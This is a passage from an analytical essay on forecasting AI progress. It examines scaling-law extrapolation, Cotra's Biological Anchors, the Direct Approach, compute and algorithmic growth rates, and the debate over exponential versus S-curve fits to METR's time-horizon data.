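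*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) builds this trade-off into a scaling law. When the compute for repeated attempts is counted, it is best to train a smaller model on much more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule implies. The study fitted two versions of its law to 85 ordinary models and used them to predict the performance of over-trained ones. The average relative errors were 2.8% and 8.4%, and both versions somewhat overestimated performance. The form of the law still held after the change in training, although the study's comparison of the best models used only about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP of training compute.

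### The extrapolator's circle

In several of these cases, small models were misleading because they differed from larger ones in a way that affected the result. To rule this out in advance, a forecaster seems to need to know things about the larger model that can only be learned by training it. The philosopher Daniel Steel examines the same difficulty in biology and social science in *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

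Scientists study a model organism, such as a rat, when they cannot experiment on their real target, such as people. The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason for doubt. Oddly, this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when scientists know least, because they are then unaware of any reason for doubt. A more careful scientist would first check that rats and people are alike in the ways that affect the result. But if checking requires full knowledge of how the cause works in people, the rat study is no longer needed, a problem called the extrapolator's circle.

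Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. The scientist works out the steps between cause and effect in the model organism, then compares the organism with the target only at the steps where they are likely to differ. When earlier steps can't be observed, the scientist can compare a later step instead, if a difference in the earlier ones would show up there.

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, a group of poisons that cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Researchers could not ethically give them to people to find out which animal was the better guide, so they compared how each species processes the poisons. The first stage was similar in all three species. In the second, mice made the poisons harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The poisons also caused the same characteristic mutation in living rats and in human cells grown in a laboratory.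 The rat was therefore the better model, and researchers reached this conclusion without tracing the whole process in people.

Part of this method can be applied to neural networks, in some respects more easily. Researchers can record and control every step of training, and they can train models of any size between the small and large ones. They also know several ways in which large runs are likely to differ from small ones, including the amount of unique text per parameter, which a laboratory can calculate before training starts, and the share of the run spent on learning-rate warm-up. Comparing that share across model sizes would have exposed one of the errors in Kaplan and colleagues' study.

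Process tracing also clarifies what it means to train two models "in the same way". Baron and colleagues found that the best weight decay grows with model size. For the same text and number of passes, a model ten times larger needs weight decay about 2.5 times as strong. Keeping the setting fixed makes the recipes look alike, but the larger model overfits more. In reinforcement learning, the share of answers that training cuts off is a late step that can be a sign of instability before the pass rate falls.

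The method has two serious limits here. First, researchers don't know which factors to compare. Biologists knew that the way a body processes a poison often determines whether it causes cancer, but there is no agreed explanation of why loss follows a power law. The candidate theories attribute it to different factors: the frequency of skills, the dimension of the data or the behaviour of softmax. Second, two models could match on every quantity researchers compared and still differ on the one that changes the shape of the curve.

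Biologists also had human cells to test, but a forecaster cannot test any part of a model that does not exist yet. The nearest substitute is the early part of the large training run, which a laboratory can compare with the early parts of smaller runs after spending only a fraction of the budget. This helps the laboratory but comes too late for anyone who wanted a forecast years ahead.

Steel describes a further difficulty, which is that an intervention can change the system it acts on. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village allowed two rice harvests a year instead of one, and villagers were better off at first. But the landowners then had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines and hired fewer labourers, whose wages suffered. Increasing compute can have a similar effect. If a training run is large enough to exhaust the supply of fresh text, the laboratory has to change its methods,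 which may change the relation between compute and performance.

A laboratory can anticipate some of these changes by imitating them in small models, for example by giving those models as little unique text per parameter as the large model will have. It cannot do this for a training method that nobody has invented, so a forecast that covers such methods still relies on simple induction.

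## Turning a scaling law into a dated forecast

A scaling law contains no dates. To get one, a forecaster has to choose an amount of compute that stands for the capability in question, then project when developers will be able to supply it.

### Inputs and a threshold

The projection usually multiplies three quantities to get the effective compute of the largest training run: the money spent on it, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from 2023, starts with a largest run that costs $61 million at 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, for a total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, the same money and chips would provide 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

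Suppose effective compute is now F and grows by a factor of g every year. It reaches a threshold T after log(T/F) / log g years. If the capability needs m times as much compute as the forecaster assumed, it arrives log m / log g years later than forecast. The table uses two values of g. The first, 3.6, is a recent estimate for physical compute alone, and the second, 10.7, also includes better algorithms.

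| Growth in effective compute per year | Delay if the threshold is 10 times too low | Delay if it is 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 5.4 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 years | 2.9 years |

Faster growth therefore reduces how far an error in the threshold shifts the forecast date. Misjudging the threshold by a given factor also shifts the date by the same number of years however distant the threshold is, whereas the shift from an error in g increases with the distance. A threshold of a million times today's effective compute is 5.8 years away at the faster rate and 10.8 years away at the slower one. For a threshold of a trillion times today's, the figures are 11.7 and 21.6 years, and the gap between them has doubled to about ten years.

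### Biological Anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called Biological Anchors. It estimates when developers will be able to afford transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra considered extrapolating the performance of models directly but could not settle on a suitable measure of performance. She took the threshold from biology instead, using several anchors:

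- the computation a human brain performs while growing up
- the computation all animals performed over the course of evolution
- the training of a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes of information
- the training of a model that needs roughly as much computation to run as a brain does, in three versions that differ in how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well, from seconds to years

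Cotra gave these anchors a combined weight of 90%, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report, and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low. The resulting estimates of the compute required spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. She then projected spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, and got a median date of about 2050, as reported in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In her covering note, she described the individual estimates as "very much in flux".

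In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) thinks the forecast's date is now implausible, since most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but that most of its assumptions held. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, and effective compute has remained a useful way to measure improvements in algorithms. Cotra was also close on how fast spending would grow and how fast compute would get cheaper. She didn't account for training runs getting longer, which added somewhat to the growth in compute.

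Alexander mostly blames one parameter. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while the later estimate he uses is 200%, a tripling. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019. The compute needed to match the 2012 model fell 44-fold in that period, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can't work on it directly before it exists, as they can on a narrow benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and Alexander counts matching the 2012 model as an easy one.

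A rough calculation supports his diagnosis. Suppose effective compute had to grow a trillionfold after 2020. It would reach that level in 2050 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 1.3 and physical compute a factor of 1.9. Raising the algorithmic factor to 3.0 moves the date to 2036. Also raising the physical compute factor to 3.6 moves it only to 2032.

David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that Alexander passes on in *Open Thread 422*, argues that most of the evidence for Cotra's starting estimate had little to do with the 2020 algorithms it was supposed to describe. She estimated that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this partly on how other machines compare with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have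 given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, but algorithms that triple in efficiency every year improve by a factor of 3.5 billion in 20 years.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) makes a broader criticism. It accepts that rough estimates can work when the errors are small and independent, because they partly cancel. If five factors are each wrong by a factor of two, their product is typically wrong by a factor of four to five, which shifts the forecast by about eight months at 10.7-fold annual growth. But one factor that is wrong by many orders of magnitude makes the product useless, however good the others are. The essay cites the evolution anchor as a warning, because more than 90% of its computation is that of nematode worms and has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build an intelligent machine.

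Alexander defends the forecast by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so dropping them barely changes the result. This supports the median, but it also means that the forecast depends almost entirely on a single comparison with the brain. That comparison is still untested. Alexander thinks the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go, but this is an impression. The growth rates are the only part of the forecast that anyone has been able to check against measurements.

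### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, look for the threshold in the loss curve. They call their method the Direct Approach and assume that "indistinguishability implies competence". If nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good as the scientists at producing them. A model may be competent and still easy to tell apart from a human, as a Go program with an inhuman style is, so the method gives an upper limit on the compute required.

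The conversion from loss to text starts with the reducible loss. If the floor of the loss curve is the true unpredictability of text, the reducible loss is the average gap between the logarithm of each token's true probability and the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An ideal judge who knew both sets of probabilities would gain, on average, that much evidence from each token about whether the model wrote the text.

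Starting from even odds, the judge needs 2.2 nats of evidence to reach odds of 9 to 1, or 90% certainty. The judge sometimes reaches the wrong verdict, which lowers the average net evidence to 1.76 nats. The number of tokens needed is therefore about 1.76 divided by the reducible loss. For Chinchilla, whose reducible loss is 0.247 on the published constants, that is about seven tokens.

People are much worse judges than this, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the result by a "slowdown" factor. Epoch AI uses a median of 53, which raises Chinchilla's seven tokens to about 380. The last step is to choose a length of text that stands for transformative AI. Epoch AI based its choice on the typical scientific paper, which is about 5,600 tokens long. To pass as human over that length, a model would need a reducible loss of 0.017, about a fifteenth of Chinchilla's. Reaching that loss with 2022 algorithms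 takes roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP on Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, but about 2 × 10^29, a hundred times less, on the re-fitted ones.

Barnett and Besiroglu suspect that the required length of text adds even more uncertainty than the scaling law. Under the published constants, a tenfold increase in length requires a tenfold cut in reducible loss, which takes about three million times the compute because of the scaling law's exponent. A tenfold increase in the slowdown factor has the same effect, and both numbers come largely from polls of Epoch AI's staff. The 80% range for the length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the middle 70% of the range for the slowdown is 10 to 290. If the two are independent, they alone give an 80% range for the required compute about 18 orders of magnitude wide. So far, this is not much better than the 20-order spread that Barnett and Besiroglu criticise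 in Biological Anchors.

They have a plan for narrowing the range. To measure the slowdown, researchers could ask volunteers to read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, then compare the results with those of an ideal judge. Researchers could also apply the method to chess and Go, where they know how much compute it took to match people. No comparable experiment could measure the brain's efficiency as a guide to AI.

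The assumption about competence is harder to test. A paper can read like real science but report experiments that nobody carried out, and a judge who sees only the text cannot tell. In his accompanying post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett supposes that high-quality papers must come from research done properly. Much of the argument depends on this assumption. The scaling law also describes loss on internet text, and loss on scientific papers may fall at a different rate. Barnett thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though he hoped it would still be a better foundation than the existing models.

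Epoch AI combined the threshold with projections of the inputs to get dates. Because the method gives an upper limit, the model first moves every requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP. For example, 10^32 becomes 10^30. The published median is 2029, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested a version of the model with a median of 2033.

| Change to the model | Median date |
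|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown of 5 to 100, instead of 6.6 to 433 | 2039 |
| Required text ten times as long | 2057 |
| Slowdown of 2 to 5 | 2076 |

The tenfold increase in length delays the median by 24 years. At a constant 10.7-fold growth, the delay would be less than five years after the adjustment towards 10^25. The delay is probably longer because growth slows in the model. The model caps spending on one training run at a fixed share of world output, between 0.014% and 1.5%, and algorithmic gains also approach a limit. Once growth has slowed, each further factor of ten takes much longer. The simple formula therefore understates the effect of a wrong threshold if the threshold lies beyond the point where the inputs reach their limits.

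Changing the scaling law itself has a smaller but still substantial effect. When Convergence Analysis replaced the published constants with the re-fitted ones in a separate version of the model, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044 and the median compute requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP.

### How fast the inputs grow

Alexander uses estimates that physical training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic progress adds a further 3.0-fold, for combined growth of about 10.7-fold. Epoch AI's figures at the start of 2025 were similar for algorithms but higher for compute, at four- to fivefold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more than estimates of compute growth.

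| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3-fold | 2.6 years |
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Computer vision, as used by Epoch AI | 2.5-fold (80% range 1.8 to 6.0) | 9 months |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (22,000-fold in total) | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Recent estimate used by Alexander | 3.0-fold | 8 months |

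If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, reaching a million times today's effective compute takes between 4.5 and 7.5 years, depending on where algorithmic progress falls within the range for computer vision. If algorithms improve 3.0-fold a year, raising the growth in physical compute from 3.6-fold to 5-fold shortens the wait only from 5.8 years to 5.1. A single annual figure for algorithms also does not capture that some improvements are worth more at larger scales.

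A reader of Barnett's post showed how much this input matters by running Tom Davidson's economic model of AI progress with requirements of 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP. The model gave dates of 2029 and 2044. When the reader doubled the return on software research, which speeds up algorithmic progress, the dates became 2027 and 2033. The same five orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the requirement then shifted the date by six years instead of 15.

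Multiplying the inputs together also treats them as independent, but algorithmic progress may depend on compute, because researchers need compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth rate of the time horizon as proportional to the growth rate of compute. Suppose the exponential growth rate of physical compute halves, so that compute grows 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If algorithms continue to improve threefold a year, a millionfold increase in effective compute takes 7.9 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, it takes 11.7 years, twice as long as before the slowdown. A forecaster who projects each input from its own past trend would miss the slowdown in algorithmic progress.

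### When the next model is not larger

Many forecasts assumed that developers would keep putting most of their compute into ever larger pretraining runs. Each main GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. Epoch AI estimated that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* reproduces a chatbot's summary of the estimates, which gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5 and about 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5. These figures are second-hand, and OpenAI has not published its own.

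If GPT-5 had followed the old pattern, it would have used about 10^27 FLOP, 20 times its estimated compute. With GPT-4's methods, the re-fitted loss law would imply a reducible loss about 15% below GPT-4's at the estimated compute, and 50% below it on the old pattern. A forecaster who inferred GPT-5's abilities from an expected pretraining run would therefore have assumed the wrong amount of compute. Even if the predicted abilities arrived on time, they would be poor evidence for the forecaster's reasoning, because some other source of improvement would have made up the difference.

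The essay attributes much of the recent speed-up to letting models compute for longer before they answer, and argues that this changed the scaling dynamics Cotra had relied on. A commenter objects that such computation soon costs more than hiring people, so it can replace larger training runs only in narrow domains. Either way, a forecast now needs separate projections for pretraining, reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use. Combining them as "algorithmic progress" keeps the formula simple but makes a one-off gain from a new method look like a steady annual rate.

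A company's total compute can keep growing even when its final training run gets smaller. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that OpenAI's total compute for research and development, including experiments, grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025, though its conversion from spending to FLOP involves guesswork. Very large training runs have also continued. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, and Epoch AI's extrapolation of the trend gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

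## Extending a capability trend through time

Many forecasters don't project inputs. They plot what the best models can do against their release dates, then extend the line. The result looks like a scaling law, but its horizontal axis is the date, as in Moore's law, and nobody can vary the date in an experiment. Over the same years, compute and the use of reinforcement learning have grown, and data and tools have improved. The fitted line does not separate the effects of these causes, so forecasters cannot tell from it when one of them is about to run out.

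In return, the forecaster needs neither a loss curve nor a loss-to-task link, because the trend is already in units of ability.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

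METR first times skilled contractors on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. The current set has 228 tasks. For 29% of them METR has no valid human times and uses an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR then runs each model about six times on every task and scores the results automatically. Finally, it fits a curve for the probability p that the model completes a task that takes a human time t:

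p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 16 hours and β at 1, the model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a human four hours and 20% of tasks that take 64 hours. It reaches 99% success only on tasks that take a human less than ten minutes.

These percentages are averages over dissimilar tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours and failed every time on another third.

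METR measures growth by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of models' horizons against release date, using the models that set a record when they came out. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at a constant interval.

### Four months or seven

METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. In January 2026, using an enlarged set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, METR put the doubling time at about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

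The table extends each rate for two years from 12 hours, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in two years | Resulting horizon in 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | First estimate, since 2019 | 11-fold | 3 |
| 196 days | January 2026, since 2019 | 13-fold | 4 |
| 131 days | January 2026, since 2023 | 48-fold | 14 |
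| 4 months | Possible pace in 2024 | 64-fold | 19 |
| 89 days | January 2026, since 2024 | 295-fold | 88 |

If growth had been steadily exponential and the measurements exact, every window would give the same rate. Either the trend has become steeper or the shorter windows contain too few models to measure it well. There is some evidence for both. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later METR's figure for the whole period since 2024 was 89 days, shorter than either. New models had come out by then, but METR had also changed the tasks, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours even though the model was the same.

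Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a partly separate check. It combines many benchmarks into one score by jointly estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, and its figures up to September 2026 show a similar pace. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean a doubling every four months, and the older pace a doubling every seven and a half. Because the rule comes from the models METR measured, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The index still makes it unlikely that the speed-up is only an effect of METR's choice of tasks.

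A short window of data is the better guide if the faster growth since 2024 reflects a lasting change, and a long window is better if it is a temporary boost. *METR Time Horizons* argues that it is temporary. It estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute and can no longer be scaled up so fast. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, when METR published a further update with longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year.

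### An S-curve fitted to the same data

No quantity can keep doubling forever. An S-shaped, or logistic, curve starts like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. METR decided against fitting one because it had seen no slowdown. It also warned that when the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small differences in the data produce very different estimated ceilings.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. They concluded that a plateau in the near future was plausible.

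A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection, so the inflection date implies a ceiling. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of 137 minutes. The horizon at the inflection should therefore be about two hours, and the ceiling about four hours.

They also proposed an explanation for why growth might look exponential and then stop. In their second model, the horizon is the product of two factors, one for the base model and one for the reasoning that developers added from late 2024:

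horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow an S-curve in time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. The second term is zero for models without reasoning. As the base model's gains slowed, reasoning improved quickly and kept the product growing. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the base term and June 2026 for the reasoning term. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, unless a new breakthrough adds another factor.

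Ge and colleagues prove a theorem for a simplified version of their model, which multiplies several equal S-curves that start one after another. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as successive curves flatten, and stops growing after the last one does. Because its growth rate can only fall, this simplified version cannot reproduce the faster growth since 2024. The fitted model can, because its reasoning term switches on partway through and has its own rate.

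To compare the curves, they calculated each curve's mean squared error on the same models they had used to fit it. The square root of that figure is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit minimised or maximised | Mean squared error | Typical error, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Squared error in the horizon | 27 | 5 |
| Two factors, S-curves | Likelihood of the task results | 204 | 14 |
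| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 | 18 |
| Two factors, flexible splines | Likelihood of the task results | 512 | 23 |
| Two factors, exponentials | Likelihood of the task results | 2,875 | 54 |

The single S-curve scores best on the error it was fitted to minimise. Because that error is measured in minutes, it gives almost all the weight to the latest models. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 15 minutes is an error of 11%, whereas a curve could miss GPT-4's entire horizon of about four minutes with little effect on its score. METR's logarithmic fit weights the two models equally. The scores depend on the fitting method as well as the shape of the curve, which is another reason for caution about the table. The model in the last row, with two exponential factors, can imitate a single exponential by making its reasoning term negligible, yet it scores eight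 times worse than METR's line.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the methods minimise different things and their own models have more parameters. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aimed to show how fragile existing forecasts are, not to produce a rigorous forecast of their own.

### What the next models showed

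The single S-curve failed almost immediately. On 4 February 2026, five days before the date on the preprint, METR added GPT-5.2 to its public list with a time horizon of about six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed later that month at 12 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May.

These figures come from the enlarged task set, so a fair comparison has to raise the ceiling from four hours to a little over five, the same increase as in GPT-5's estimate. Opus 4.6's central estimate is still more than twice the raised ceiling. However, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. That estimate alone therefore does not quite rule out the ceiling, but the models' estimates together do.

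But the long-run exponential forecast was also wrong. Starting from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025, doubling every seven months gives about five and a half hours for February 2026, less than half of what METR measured. Doubling every four months gives eight and a half hours. The new models are evidence against an early plateau and for the steeper recent trend, but they provide little support for the claim that growth has followed one exponential since 2019.

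The two-factor model was not refuted in February, since it agrees with METR's line until July. In the model, each factor had reached at least half its final size by June 2026, so the horizon could at most quadruple after that. The seven-month line from GPT-5 gives about eight hours for June, so the ceiling is at most about 32 hours. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take about 40 hours, a working week. If that figure holds, the two-factor model has failed too, but the margin is small and the tasks have changed again.

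None of this rules out an S-curve with a higher ceiling. A logistic curve falls below the exponential it began as by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower, or one doubling behind, at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. At the recent pace, one doubling is about four months of progress, while the interval for Opus 4.6 spans nearly four doublings. The trend could therefore pass an inflection point without METR noticing, and a rival curve with a later bend would fit the existing data about as well, as with Goodman's "grue". Someone who proposes an S-curve has to state the ceiling beforehand, as Ge and colleagues in effect did, so that it can be tested against the next models.

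### How long an unexplained trend should last

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses the failed S-curve as a warning. He also cites United Nations projections of birth rates and official projections of solar power, in which forecasters kept predicting that a steady trend was about to flatten. He then argues for a default expectation.

1. Every exponential trend eventually flattens, but this does not tell us when.
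2. The best way to date the end is to understand the process. An epidemiologist who knows how many people are still susceptible can forecast when an epidemic will slow.
3. Nobody understands AI progress that well. Forecasters know what data centres cost, but not why scaling laws work or how long researchers will keep finding new methods.
4. People who know only a trend's age have no reason to think that they are seeing it just before its end.
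5. They should therefore expect it to last about as long again, a rule known as Lindy's law.
6. The AI trend began in about 2019, so it should last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

The 22% comes from a Pareto distribution, under which a trend that has lasted *a* years lasts at least *t* more with probability (*a*/(*a* + *t*))^*k*. Alexander's figure requires *k* = 1. A trend that has lasted seven years then has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more, and its median remaining life equals its current age.

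He describes Lindy's law in terms of the average in one place and the median in another, and the two give different forecasts. With k = 1, the average remaining life is infinite. For the average to equal the trend's age, k has to be 2, which raises the chance that the trend will end within two years to 40%. The choice of start date affects the forecast even more.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of an end within two years, k = 1 | The same, k = 2 |
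|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, deep learning | 14 years | 13% | 23% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, his chosen start | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, the faster pace | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

The last row matters most for anyone using a four-month doubling time. That pace is only about two years old, so even by Alexander's own rule it has a 50% chance of lasting two more. A forecaster who assumes the four-month pace can't use the age of the seven-year trend to estimate how long that pace will last.

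The fourth premise is also weaker than it looks, because people choose which trends to discuss. A list of trends that continued past their predicted end leaves out those that stopped when critics said they would. Alexander does include one that stopped, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then levelled off at about 3,500 km/h. Lindy's law also concerns any change in a trend's shape, so an acceleration would end the old trend just as a plateau would, and an acceleration apparently did so in 2024.

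Alexander is right that "all exponentials flatten" is no argument for a plateau next year. But the 22% figure depends too much on arbitrary choices to serve as a probability. The rough projections of spending, chips and algorithms in the previous section also provide partial knowledge, which is better than none.

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond took a more empirical approach in their 2016 paper *How predictable is technological progress?* They collected cost records for 53 technologies and treated each as a random walk with drift: the logarithm of cost moves by a steady amount each year, plus a random shock that later years do not undo. They then made forecasts from past dates and checked that the errors grew as the theory implies. In the simplest version, with independent shocks of standard deviation K and a trend estimated from m years of data, the variance of the error after τ years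 is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the accumulation of future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated slope. Suppose yearly shocks to the time horizon have a standard deviation of one doubling. With seven years of data, a forecast is typically off by a factor of 3 after two years and 8 after five. With only two years of data, those factors rise to 4 and 18. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for correlated shocks, which make the errors larger. A straight-line fit to METR's chart instead assumes that departures from the line are temporary, so its error bands widen too slowly if progress behaves like a random walk.

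### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Extending the line also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. METR's formula makes this assumption by treating difficulty as a straight-line function of the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested it on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models by letting the data determine the shape of the relation. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, though the relation is close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than their baseline, a variant of METR's method, on all 12 measures they used.

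The best models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4, at four minutes in March 2023, and o1, at about 40 minutes in December 2024. Growth rates for windows that begin in 2023 or early 2024 therefore include some gains in horizon that required little gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and the flat stretch does not explain all of it. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). This suggests that METR's chart tracks a real ability quite well but that its labels in hours are less reliable. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the straight line, so there may be another flat or steep stretch above the present range.

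METR itself calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its 2026 task set. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and by spring the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks it had. After the Opus 4.6 result, METR's David Rein publicly stressed how noisy the measurement is, Lee reports. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came with the longer tasks, but METR adds in the full title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

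Other objections concern what the hours measure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are artificial and that the people METR timed were a small, unrepresentative sample of its peers. Every task is scored automatically, few penalise mistakes and none involves other people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that 50% success is a low bar. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours at 50% success but about four hours at 80%. METR agrees with much of this. It says its times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor than to those of an expert who knows the project, and that models do worse on messier tasks.

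The effect of such errors on a forecast depends on whether they change the trend's level or its slope. If every horizon is ten times too long, the doubling time is unchanged, but a forecast of when models will reach a given length is 3.3 doublings too early. That is 13 months if the doubling time is four months and 23 if it is seven. If the gap between test tasks and real work keeps widening, the slope is wrong and no fixed correction helps. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, at widely different levels, which is some evidence that the errors affect the level rather than the slope. On video understanding, though, the time a task takes humans hardly predicted whether a model would succeed, so a time horizon means little there.

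### Horizons in laboratories' own work

Naam argues that the gap is widening, using figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how often AI agents complete tasks for the companies' researchers. At 80% success, he finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates derived from Epoch AI's index and METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long. METR's explanation is that an expert works faster than a contractor new to the project, which might account for up to a tenfold difference.

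A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close such a gap, so his case depends on his further claim that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks imply.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to the two rates in each month, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives these horizons.

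| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

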